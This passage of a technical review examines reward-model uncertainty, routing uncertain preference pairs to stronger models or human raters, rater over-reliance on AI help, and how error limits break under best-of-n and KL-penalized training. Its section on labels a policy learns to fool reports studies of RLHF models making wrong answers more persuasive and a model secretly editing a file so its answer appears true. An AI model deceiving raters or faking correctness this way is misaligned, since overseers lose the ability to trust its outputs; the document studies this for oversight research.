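To estimate how unfamiliar a pair is, Xu, Lu and colleagues used a method called a spectral-normalized Gaussian process, or SNGP. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer of the network can stretch or distort distances between inputs, so that unfamiliar pairs remain far from familiar ones. The last layer then describes each pair with a list φ of 4,096 numbers. After training, one further pass over the training data builds a matrix Σ from the φ of every training pair. The uncertainty of a new pair is:

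u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀΣφ)

The term φᵀΣφ is small when the training data contained many pairs with similar features and large when it contained few. The reward model can therefore produce a preference and an uncertainty estimate in one pass over a pair, whereas an ensemble needs several models. Adding SNGP lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on both RewardBench and RM-Bench.

The researchers sent the pairs above the uncertainty threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model. To test whether the uncertainty was useful, they also sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives accuracy over all 11,943 comparisons in RM-Bench, including those DeepSeek-R1 judged.

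| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, sent by uncertainty | Accuracy, sent at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 is much more accurate than the reward model, so sending it even randomly chosen pairs should help. When 26.7 percent of the pairs were sent, choosing them at random added 5.5 percentage points and choosing them by uncertainty added 8.6, so about 3 points of the gain came from the uncertainty score.

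Most of the gain was in subjects where the reward model was weak. At the same threshold, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 73.8 percent on mathematics, but only from 91.2 to 92.6 percent on safety, where DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.0 percent.

The combination can also do better than either judge alone. On the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, the reward model was right 95.8 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95.5 percent, but together they reached 98.3 percent at the lowest threshold. Learning to defer aims for this kind of gain, although Xu, Lu and colleagues did not estimate where DeepSeek-R1 would be wrong.

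Uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge than random ones. Judging all of RM-Bench took 2,200 seconds when 26.7 percent of pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1 based on uncertainty, 1,979 seconds when the same number were sent at random, and 5,642 seconds when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair. If uncertain pairs also take people longer, a developer who budgets for human labels using the average time per pair will underestimate the cost.

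### Escalation during policy training

Xu, Lu and colleagues then used the same router to train a policy, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 19,456 prompts. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, which made six pairs. The reward model judged each pair and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, whose verdict counted as a reward difference of 2, 0 or −2.

They tested the trained policies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. A language model compares each policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4, and the table shows how often the policy won.

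| Judge used in training | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.5% |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% |
| Sent by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% |
| Sent by uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% |
| Sent by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% |
| Sent at random | 6.4% | 26.5% |
| Sent at random | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Sent at random | 17.5% | 28.5% |

Selecting pairs by uncertainty did better than selecting them at random at all three thresholds, by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. But differences of this size may be chance. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, and the largest improvement over using the reward model alone was 1.7 points. Sending a random 6.4 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, the better judge, even appeared to make the policy worse.

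Other benchmarks showed small gains too. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate rose from 25.40 percent with the reward model alone to 26.45 percent with the most escalation. On MT-Bench, the average score rose from 7.65 to 7.71 out of 10, but one of the policies trained with random choice also scored 7.71. The evidence that uncertainty helps find a reward model's errors is much stronger than the evidence that escalating uncertain pairs produces a better policy.

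An uncertainty threshold of 1.30 sent 44.1 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 on RM-Bench but only 9.0 percent during training, so a developer can't use a benchmark to predict how many human labels a training run will need. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of requests within what the stronger judge can handle.

They propose sending the most uncertain pairs to people as future work. People would be hard to fit into this kind of training, because the policy can't be updated until the judgments arrive. The run with the most escalation sent out 21,363 pairs. At two minutes per pair, a person would need about 700 hours to judge them all, and each batch of a few hundred would hold up the next update. A developer could instead let training continue and use the human labels later to retrain the reward model.

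The researchers also did not measure what share of the judgments the reward model kept during training were wrong, which would have required labels for the policy's new responses.

### Reducing the weight of uncertain rewards

A developer can let an uncertain response influence the policy less instead of asking another judge about it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a reward model that gives each response a range of plausible rewards, where a wide range means the reward is unreliable. They use a conformal method to set the width so that the range contains the true reward with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, if the calibration and new responses are exchangeable.

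In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. One response gives a useful tip and earns a reward of 8. Another is long and full of buzzwords, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 20. The four responses in the group have an average reward of 9. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. The policy therefore learns to imitate the bad response.

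Pan and colleagues convert each range into a noise variance and subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the rewards. What is left is the signal variance. They then calculate each advantage as:

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) × (reward − average reward) / √(signal variance)

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the bad response and 1 for each of the others. The rewards have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so the signal variance is about 18. The bad response's advantage falls from +1.66 to about +0.40. But the good response's advantage stays negative, going from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the average reward still includes the mistaken 20. Giving a wrong reward less weight limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward. A person who spotted the mistake could replace the 20 with a low reward, which would lower the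 average. The good response would then have a positive advantage if the other two responses were worse.

The published experiments test the ranges only on fixed data. The researchers picked the half of the responses with the least uncertain rewards and measured how far the predicted rewards were from the recorded ones. On HelpSteer, a set of responses rated for helpfulness, the mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.611 for a random half and 0.396 for the best competing method. This supports using the width of the range to decide what to escalate, though the advantage over existing methods is small on this dataset. The main comparison does not report how often the ranges contained the recorded reward, which is what the conformal guarantee is about.

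The paper claims in its abstract to reduce reward hacking and improve alignment, but it reports no results from policy training. It leaves broader tests of that kind to future work and acknowledges that a severe shift in the policy's responses could make the ranges unreliable.

### Choosing which preference labels to buy

Escalation is easier to arrange before policy training, while a developer is still building the preference data. Nothing then has to wait for an annotator. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to spend a small budget of human labels on the pairs that a language model is most likely to have labelled wrongly:

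1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then calculates the reward gap in favour of GPT-4o's choice for each pair.
3. If the gap is strongly negative, the developer reverses GPT-4o's label without asking anyone. People label the pairs with the next most negative gaps.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and on the pairs with large positive gaps, then repeats the process.

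Unlike the scores described earlier, the score in step 3 compares two judges. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels will reproduce their general pattern. If it disagrees with one of those labels, the label probably doesn't fit the pattern and may be a mistake.

The researchers tested the method on TL;DR and on HH-RLHF, a collection of about 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. They ran it on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6 percent of the full dataset raised accuracy on test pairs from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. On TL;DR, labels for 7 percent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

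How the developer used the labels mattered as much as which pairs people labelled. The method repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out doubtful pairs that nobody has checked. In a test on HH-RLHF with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as the first labeller, accuracy rose from 75.0 to 87.7 percent in five rounds. Without the repetition and filtering, accuracy reached only 75.8 percent, almost the same as with no human labels, probably because the machine labels far outnumbered the human ones.

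To test the finished data, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained policy's responses with those of the policy before this training. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on the new method's labels won 58.1 percent of comparisons, versus 55.7 percent with a full set of labels described as human and 49.2 percent with GPT-4o's labels. On TL;DR the figures were 62.3, 60.2 and 59.2 percent, in the same order.

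A reward model helped determine the "human" labels behind these results, which appear to show full human quality for about a fifteenth of the work. The researchers trained this model on all the original human labels. Wherever its output differed from a person's label, they reversed the label, which changed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. They treated the revised labels as correct throughout and drew the "human" answers from them.

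Every revised label is therefore the choice of a reward model trained on the complete set of human labels. The experiment shows that another reward model can learn to reproduce those choices from a small number of them, which is easier than predicting people's choices because a reward model is more consistent than a crowd of annotators. The figure of 6 to 7 percent also leaves out all the human work that went into producing the revised labels.

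The original human labels agree with the revised ones on only 75 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, and GPT-4o's accuracy against the revised labels was 74.7 percent. By this standard, the original annotators were hardly better than GPT-4o, so paying them to label the difficult pairs might have gained very little.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues defend the revision by pointing out that both datasets contain many careless labels. They also found that policies trained on the revised labels did better than those trained on the originals, with win rates of 55.7 against 51.0 percent on HH-RLHF and 60.2 against 59.4 percent on TL;DR. This suggests that the revision fixed more mistakes than it introduced, at least as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a real annotator's labels would not come already corrected. In a fair test, people would label the chosen pairs, and the result would be compared with a separate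 set of careful labels.

### Guarantees and policy training

| Study | What happened to uncertain cases | Guarantee | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Went to the next model, then set aside | Limits selective risk for at least 90% of calibration sets | None |
| Badshah and colleagues | Set aside | Claims to limit average selective risk, but the proof fails | None |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | Went to DeepSeek-R1 | None | Yes, on the policy's own new responses |
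| Pan and colleagues | Received less weight | Range contains the true reward with a chosen probability, on average | Proposed, with no results |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | Received stored labels in place of a person's | None | Yes, but on a fixed set of responses |

No study in the table tracked a reward model's selective risk while a policy was learning from it. The two studies that trained a policy had no guarantee, and only one of them used the reward model to judge the policy's responses as the policy changed. The studies that measured whether a guarantee held used responses from models that were not training against the judge.

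## Do people correct the cases handed to them?

In the experiments described so far on reward models and other preference judges, no person judged the escalated pairs. Escalating a pair helps only when the reward model would have been wrong and the person is right, and it adds an error in the reverse case. If both would have given the same answer, the developer pays for a judgment that doesn't change the answer.

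### Opportunity and risk

Suppose a reward model and a person both judge the same 1,000 pairs, and a panel of experts then works out the correct answers:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 500 | 200 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 200 |

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases where only the person is right the opportunity, and the share where only the model is right the risk. Here the opportunity is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever at least one of the two had it, so:

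perfect router's accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity

In the example this is 70 + 10 = 80 percent. The more accurate judge always has less to gain from the other, so the perfect router's gain over it is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Researchers call it human–AI complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone.

An escalation rule changes accuracy by the opportunity minus the risk, counted only over the pairs it escalates. This is the deferral rule applied to a group of pairs instead of a single pair. Escalating all 1,000 pairs would lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. Escalating 200 pairs, including 60 that only the person gets right and 30 that only the model gets right, would raise it by 3 points.

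The perfect router's accuracy can be high even if the person knows nothing, so a large opportunity doesn't show that a good router is possible. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would be right on about half of the model's 300 errors. That gives an opportunity of 15 percent, which is more than the person in the table offers. No real rule could select the pairs where the coin happened to be right, because nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

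When there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the model and the person is right whenever they disagree. The developer can therefore measure both the opportunity and the risk by having experts check only the 300 disagreements.

### Three tests with human raters

Jain and colleagues found that fact-checking improved when people judged the sentences their AI rater was least confident about. The AI judged 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences correctly. The human raters, recruited online without a test of their fact-checking skill, were right 75.1 percent of the time individually, and a majority vote among about five of them was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the human answers for those sentences gave about 30 more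 correct judgments and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers chose their confidence threshold from among those with the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences, so 89.3 percent is probably slightly too high. Still, a range of other thresholds also did better than the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the idea on 1,886 questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. They set aside one group of questions that the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered almost perfectly, and tested their routing rules on 952 of the others. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of these and the human majority on 49.9 percent. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. Given the 19-point difference in accuracy, the AI must have been right and the majority wrong on about 28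 percent.

The best rule reached 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

Shi and colleagues ran the largest test, with 3,957 items from eight datasets and 35,613 judgments by 416 raters. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting lies and checking facts. People and AI were almost equally accurate this time. The majority vote of three raters was right on 62.5 percent of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. A perfect router, which always picks the correct judgment when either is correct, would therefore have reached 78.0 percent.

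They also found that people complemented an AI better than a second AI did. On the held-out test items, a perfect router choosing between people and one of the two models would have scored 78.1 or 79.1 percent, depending on the model. It would have scored 74.9 percent choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, because the two models made more of the same mistakes.

The real routers captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each, they reported the routing policy that did best on the test items, which favours the routers. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better single judge. This comparison is demanding because the better judge varied between datasets, and a developer might not know in advance which it would be. But a router that can't beat the better judge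 on average gives little reason to pay for human labels on every kind of task.

### Why fact-checking was different

In the fact-checking study, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that people were less accurate than the AI on such cases. GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7 percent of the questions where it was least confident, while unaided people were right on 28.4 percent of them. Handing all of these questions to unaided people would have lowered accuracy.

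The kind of question probably explains much of this contrast. Anyone with a search engine has a reasonable chance of checking a factual sentence, even one that confused an AI, but a graduate-level science question that is hard for GPT-5-mini is usually hard for a layperson too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of such questions, the AI scored 68.2 percent and the human majority 44.3 percent. All the raters were laypeople, and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues note that experts might have done much better.

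The human raters in Shi and colleagues' study were nearly as accurate as the AI, so weak human judgment can't explain the results. The routers failed because they couldn't identify when to use the human answer. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73 percent of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68 percent of the time. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker guide to whether they were right, at 64 percent on the same measure. The researchers also fitted one routing policy per model to all the training datasets together, although the same confidence can mean different things on a culture quiz and a test of lie detection.

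Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem. On their three deception datasets, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could help. People also had something to add on these tasks. On Hidden Agenda, for example, the human majority scored slightly higher than the AI (83.3 to 81.7 percent), and people caught attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed.

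In the fact-checking study, the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence made up 15 percent of the total but contained almost half of its errors. That study used a realistic sample of Gemini's responses to users, most of which the AI could judge easily. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which their screening models scored below 70 percent, to leave room for people to contribute. This may have left them with many questions on which models are wrong but confident.

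None of the three studies tested a reward model on preference pairs, so a developer has to check which result applies. They can have people judge a sample of the pairs below the proposed threshold, then have experts settle the cases where the raters and the reward model disagree. If the experts side with the reward model more often than with the raters, the escalation rule would make the labels worse.

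### Over-reliance on AI help

Developers can also try to make raters more accurate by giving them AI assistance. But raters may over-rely on the AI and do worse with its help than without it on the cases it gets wrong. Escalation can improve the result only in those cases.

Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output and gave a tenth group no help. Showing search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best. On the uncertain sentences that the AI judged correctly, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. On the uncertain sentences that the AI got wrong, raters scored 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

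Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score. When they saw the verdict alone, their drop in accuracy on cases the AI got wrong was not statistically significant.

In a further experiment, a majority vote among raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5 percent of the uncertain sentences, which brought total accuracy to 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of the gain over the earlier 89.3 percent, because people from the previous experiments could take part again. By a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. Combining their majority vote with the AI gave 90.3 percent, and showing them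 evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, made them less accurate.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed raters the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the AI was least confident, raters' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. Raters improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had got wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting correct answers that the developer already had from the AI.

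The researchers also tried having the model split each question into smaller ones and pass only the uncertain ones to people. This worked fairly well for questions about long texts but not at all for detecting deception. In one example, an AI might have been behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, but the model wrote subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behaviour.

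Shi and colleagues tested versions of both methods and measured the effect on the opportunity. Raters who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and without confidence scores, were right on 61.7 percent of all items, compared with 62.5 percent for unaided raters. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. This reduces the opportunity from 12.7 to about 7 percent and the perfect router's accuracy from 78 to about 72 percent.

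With the subtask method, which used Gemini, the raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement, even though the raters had become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

These comparisons may overstate the harm from assistance in general. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not establish cause and effect, and their assistants couldn't search the web, unlike the models they tested on factual questions. The assistants also proposed answers, the kind of help Jain and colleagues had found risky.

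### Where experts still judge better

Experts can judge better than current models when a task depends on experience that is hard to put into a checklist. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare experiment proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. This is closer to a reward model's work than answering exam questions, because the judge has to choose the better of two texts.

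For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the judgments that the researchers were strongly confident in and in which the two scores differed by at least 2 on a 5-point scale. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these choices. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and almost all the models were close enough to 50 percent that their results might have been due to chance.

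With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong also objected that the researchers in *TASTE* seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used little computation and no web search. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time.

The way Baig and colleagues collected their labels is also useful for escalation. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on an estimated 53 percent of pairs. After the discussions, agreement on the strongly confident judgments was 68 percent. Some of the earlier disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal. If a developer had escalated these pairs to a single expert working alone, a second expert would have agreed with the label only slightly more often than chance.

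### Labels that a policy learns to fool

The TASTE labels record which proposals experts preferred, and nobody knows which would have led to better research. Most preference labels in RLHF also measure approval, and a policy can learn to gain approval without being right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story or solved a programming problem. They then compared people's decisions with the known solutions. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the stories and 18.3 percent for the programs.

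If training made a policy's wrong answers more persuasive, it would affect an escalation rule even if the answers got no worse. Suppose people check 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and approve 12 of the wrong ones. After training, 40 are still wrong, but they are more persuasive and people approve 20 of them, so the human labels contain eight more errors. If the reward model also approves those eight answers, both are now wrong in cases where only the person was right before. The reward model then agrees with people at least as often as it did before training, and its measured selective risk may even fall.

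Approval now matches the truth at a different rate, but the rater may still give the same verdict on any particular answer. The usual assumption that labels stay fixed while the inputs shift can therefore still hold when the label is approval.

People can also be fooled because they see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a model that gives the user a pleasing answer and secretly edits a file so that the answer appears true. The user rewards the answer, so training makes this behaviour more likely.

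The evidence from Wen and colleagues is weaker than it appears. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the policy received only a short piece of each story. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, that piece didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

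Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52 to 50 percent during training, but now it rose from 49 to 72 percent. They conclude that the missing text entirely explains why the reward rose while accuracy fell, but their own further test doesn't support this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right, but the newer model or the reasoning step may have stopped the decline.

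They also didn't repeat the part of the study with human raters, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers has not been tested under better conditions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

The original researchers replied to the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, alongside its LessWrong version. They argue that hiding the story from the reward model was realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. That fairly describes many paid raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, which then had little to learn except how to persuade. The experiment is best seen as a warning about tasks where neither the policy nor its judge can find out what is true.

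### Can better help or better raters repair the labels?

One response to misleading outputs is to give raters the means to check them. The results with the full stories are encouraging, although the judge was a reward model, not a person. For human raters, quotations from sources seem more useful than an AI's opinion in the fact-checking results, because raters who saw the quotations made good use of them without becoming significantly worse at judging the cases the AI got wrong. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice. They want researchers to test such methods on answers that a model gets wrong with high confidence, since an escalation rule based on confidence would never send these to people.

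Using better-qualified raters is another possible fix, and the TASTE results show that experts can still outperform models on some judgments. But experts cost more, and they help only if they have enough time and can see what the model did. A pharmacist who has three minutes and no access to the cited study may approve the same false claim that a layperson would.

Quotations helped people judge a model's output, but neither Jain and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained a policy on their raters' judgments. A policy trained that way might learn to select quotations that are accurate but misleading, so a developer would need to keep checking a sample of the approved answers against the full sources.

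## Which guarantees fail once a policy is trained against the reward model?

Careful human judges can correct only the pairs that reach them. For the judgments a reward model makes alone, the developer relies on error limits. All the limits described so far assume that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Training a policy against the reward model or using best-of-n selection changes that distribution.

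### Selection multiplies a rare error

Suppose a reward model compares each response with a fixed answer that a person wrote for the same prompt. The developer draws 1,000 responses from the reference policy, accepts the reward model's judgment on the 500 that it scores far enough above the fixed answer, and sends the other 500 to people. Of the 500 accepted responses, 490 are better than the fixed answer. The other 10 are worse because they contain a flaw such as an invented citation, but the reward model gives them the highest scores.

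The joint error rate is 1 percent and the selective risk is 2 percent. With 499 calibration labels, the developer would expect about 5 accepted errors, far fewer than the 24 that conformal risk control allows under a 5 percent limit. If the reward model's average confidence in the 500 judgments is 98 percent, the model is also well calibrated on average.

The developer then switches to best-of-16. The reward model picks a flawed response whenever at least one of the 16 is flawed, which happens with this probability:

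1 − 0.99^16 = 14.9 percent

With best-of-100, the figure is 63 percent.

The scores have not changed, so a flawed response still clears the threshold by the same margin and never triggers an escalation. Escalation almost stops, because the selected response falls below the threshold only if all 16 responses do, a chance of about 1 in 65,000. A developer who watched the average reward, the confidence and the escalation rate would see all three improve while the selective risk rose from 2 to 14.9 percent.

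Chow's rule and the deferral rule don't depend on how often each input occurs, so both would still make the right choice after the policy changed if the developer knew the true probabilities for every response. But the reward model's confidence matched its accuracy only on average over the reference policy's responses. Best-of-16 changes how often each kind of response occurs, and judgments made with at least 98 percent confidence are now about 85 percent accurate.

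### What a limit on the shift buys

A response's density ratio is how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the reference policy. If the threshold and the correct judgment of each response stay the same, then:

new joint error rate = old joint error rate × average density ratio of the accepted errors

This average covers the errors the reward model made on the reference policy's responses. The developer has seen few of those errors, so a useful limit has to come from what is known about the shift as a whole.

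For best-of-n, the density ratio has a simple formula. Suppose a response scores higher than a share q of the reference policy's responses. The best of n draws scores below that level only if all n draws do, which has probability q^n. The density ratio is the rate at which this probability grows with q, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves for rewards without ties:

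density ratio = n × q^(n−1)

With n = 16, a response of median reward becomes about 1/2,000 as likely, while a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, one at the 99th 13.8 times, and one at the very top 16 times. Because 16 is the largest possible increase, a joint error rate of 1 percent can rise to at most 16 percent. It actually rises to 14.9 percent, close to this limit, because the flawed responses occupy the top 1 percent of the ranking.

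Developers more often know the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when n = 16. Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every possible response is very unlikely, as with long answers.

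To turn the divergence into an error limit, we can sort the responses into two groups, accepted errors and everything else. Merging responses into groups never increases the KL divergence, so the new joint error rate p must satisfy:

p × ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.99) ≤ 1.84

The left side reaches 1.84 when p is about 55 percent.

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of responses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives limits on this and several other distances for best-of-n. For n = 16, the total variation distance is at most 0.78. The accepted errors are one such set, so their probability can rise by at most 78 percentage points, from 1 to 79 percent.

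Mroueh also gives an upper limit of 7.26 for the chi-squared divergence, which is the density ratio averaged over the new policy's responses, minus 1. If the old joint error rate is ε, the new one is at most ε + √(7.26 × ε × (1 − ε)), which is 28 percent in this example.

| What the developer knows about best-of-16 | Value | Highest joint error rate if it was 1% | Highest joint error rate if it was 0.1% |
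|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 16% | 1.6% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 28% | 8.6% |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 55% | 36% |
| Total variation distance | 0.78 | 79% | 78% |

The limits get weaker down the table because each measure allows more of the shift to land on the errors. A cap on the density ratio applies to every response separately. The other three measures summarize the whole shift, so their limits must also cover policies much worse than best-of-16. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of 1.84 could make the flawed responses 55 times as likely and everything else about half as likely. The chi-squared divergence rules that policy out because it averages the ratio itself, and a ratio of 55 raises that average far more than the average logarithm. The total variation distance only measures how much probability has moved, so all of it could have moved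 to the flawed responses.

A stricter threshold can make up for the shift if the developer knows the largest density ratio. To keep the joint error rate at 1 percent under best-of-16, the developer would aim for one sixteenth of that rate, or 0.0625 percent, on the reference policy. Conformal risk control then needs at least 1,599 labels, and with exactly that many it allows no accepted errors. If the developer knew only the KL divergence, the target would be about 1 in 10^82, which no calibration set could confirm. No target would be strict enough if only the total variation distance were known.

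Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance, gives a looser bound here than using the KL divergence directly. It limits the distance to √(1.84 / 2), or 0.96, which allows a joint error rate of up to 97 percent, compared with 55 percent for the direct bound.

The order of the table also depends on a small error rate. If the joint error rate starts at 6.25 percent, a density ratio of up to 16 allows it to reach 100 percent, while the KL divergence limits it to about 82.5 percent.

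### When both responses are new

In RLHF, the reward model often compares two responses from the policy under training, rather than one response and a fixed answer. The density ratio of a pair is then the product of the two responses' ratios. For two best-of-16 responses it can reach 16 × 16 = 256, so the cap puts no useful limit on a joint error rate that starts at 1 percent. The KL divergence only doubles, to 3.67 nats, but the bound based on it still allows the joint error rate to reach 88 percent.

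The real increase may be much smaller. Suppose again that 1 percent of the reference policy's responses are flawed, and that the reward model confidently prefers a flawed response to a sound one. About 2 percent of reference pairs contain exactly one flawed response, compared with 25.3 percent of pairs in which both responses are best-of-16. A developer who knows that these errors occur only in pairs with a flawed response can apply the cap to each response in the pair separately. Each then has at most a 16 percent chance of being flawed, so at most 32 percent of pairs can contain an error.

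Selective risk equals the joint error rate divided by the acceptance rate, so it grows faster than the joint error rate if the acceptance rate falls. The acceptance rate may fall because two selected responses both tend to score highly, which puts their scores closer together. If rewards follow a bell curve, best-of-16 nearly halves their spread, so fewer pairs have a gap large enough to accept. In the example, the joint error rate rises about 13-fold, from 2 to 25.3 percent. If the acceptance rate also falls from 40 to 35 percent, selective risk rises almost 15-fold, from 5 to 72 percent.

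A cap on the density ratio can't limit selective risk by itself, since the new policy might stop producing any of the responses that the reward model used to judge correctly. But the developer can measure the new acceptance rate without labels. If the joint error rate (the share of all judgments that are both accepted and wrong) is at most 16 percent and the reward model accepts 80 percent of the new judgments, the selective risk is at most 16/80, or 20 percent.

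### What a KL penalty permits

In best-of-n, the choice of n caps the density ratio. A policy trained with a KL penalty has no such simple cap. The best penalized policy is the reference policy reweighted by e^(reward/β), so its density ratio is:

e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the average of e^(reward/β) over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the ratio can't exceed e^(R/β). For rewards between 0 and 5, that cap is about 148 when β = 1 and 5 × 10^21 when β = 0.1.

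The error rate depends on how far the flawed responses outscore the others. Suppose 1 percent of the reference policy's responses are flawed and score half a point higher than the rest, which all score the same. The optimal KL-penalized policy then produces a flawed response 1.6 percent of the time with β = 1 and 60 percent of the time with β = 0.1. In the second case, its KL divergence from the reference policy is still just 2.1 nats, slightly more than the 1.84 of best-of-16 sampling.

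If the flawed responses score 0.48 points higher and β is 0.1, the divergence is 1.84 and the joint error rate is 55 percent, the worst case that the KL limit allows. A developer can't dismiss that limit as too pessimistic, because training with a KL penalty can reach it. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which helps, but then the formula no longer gives the density ratio.

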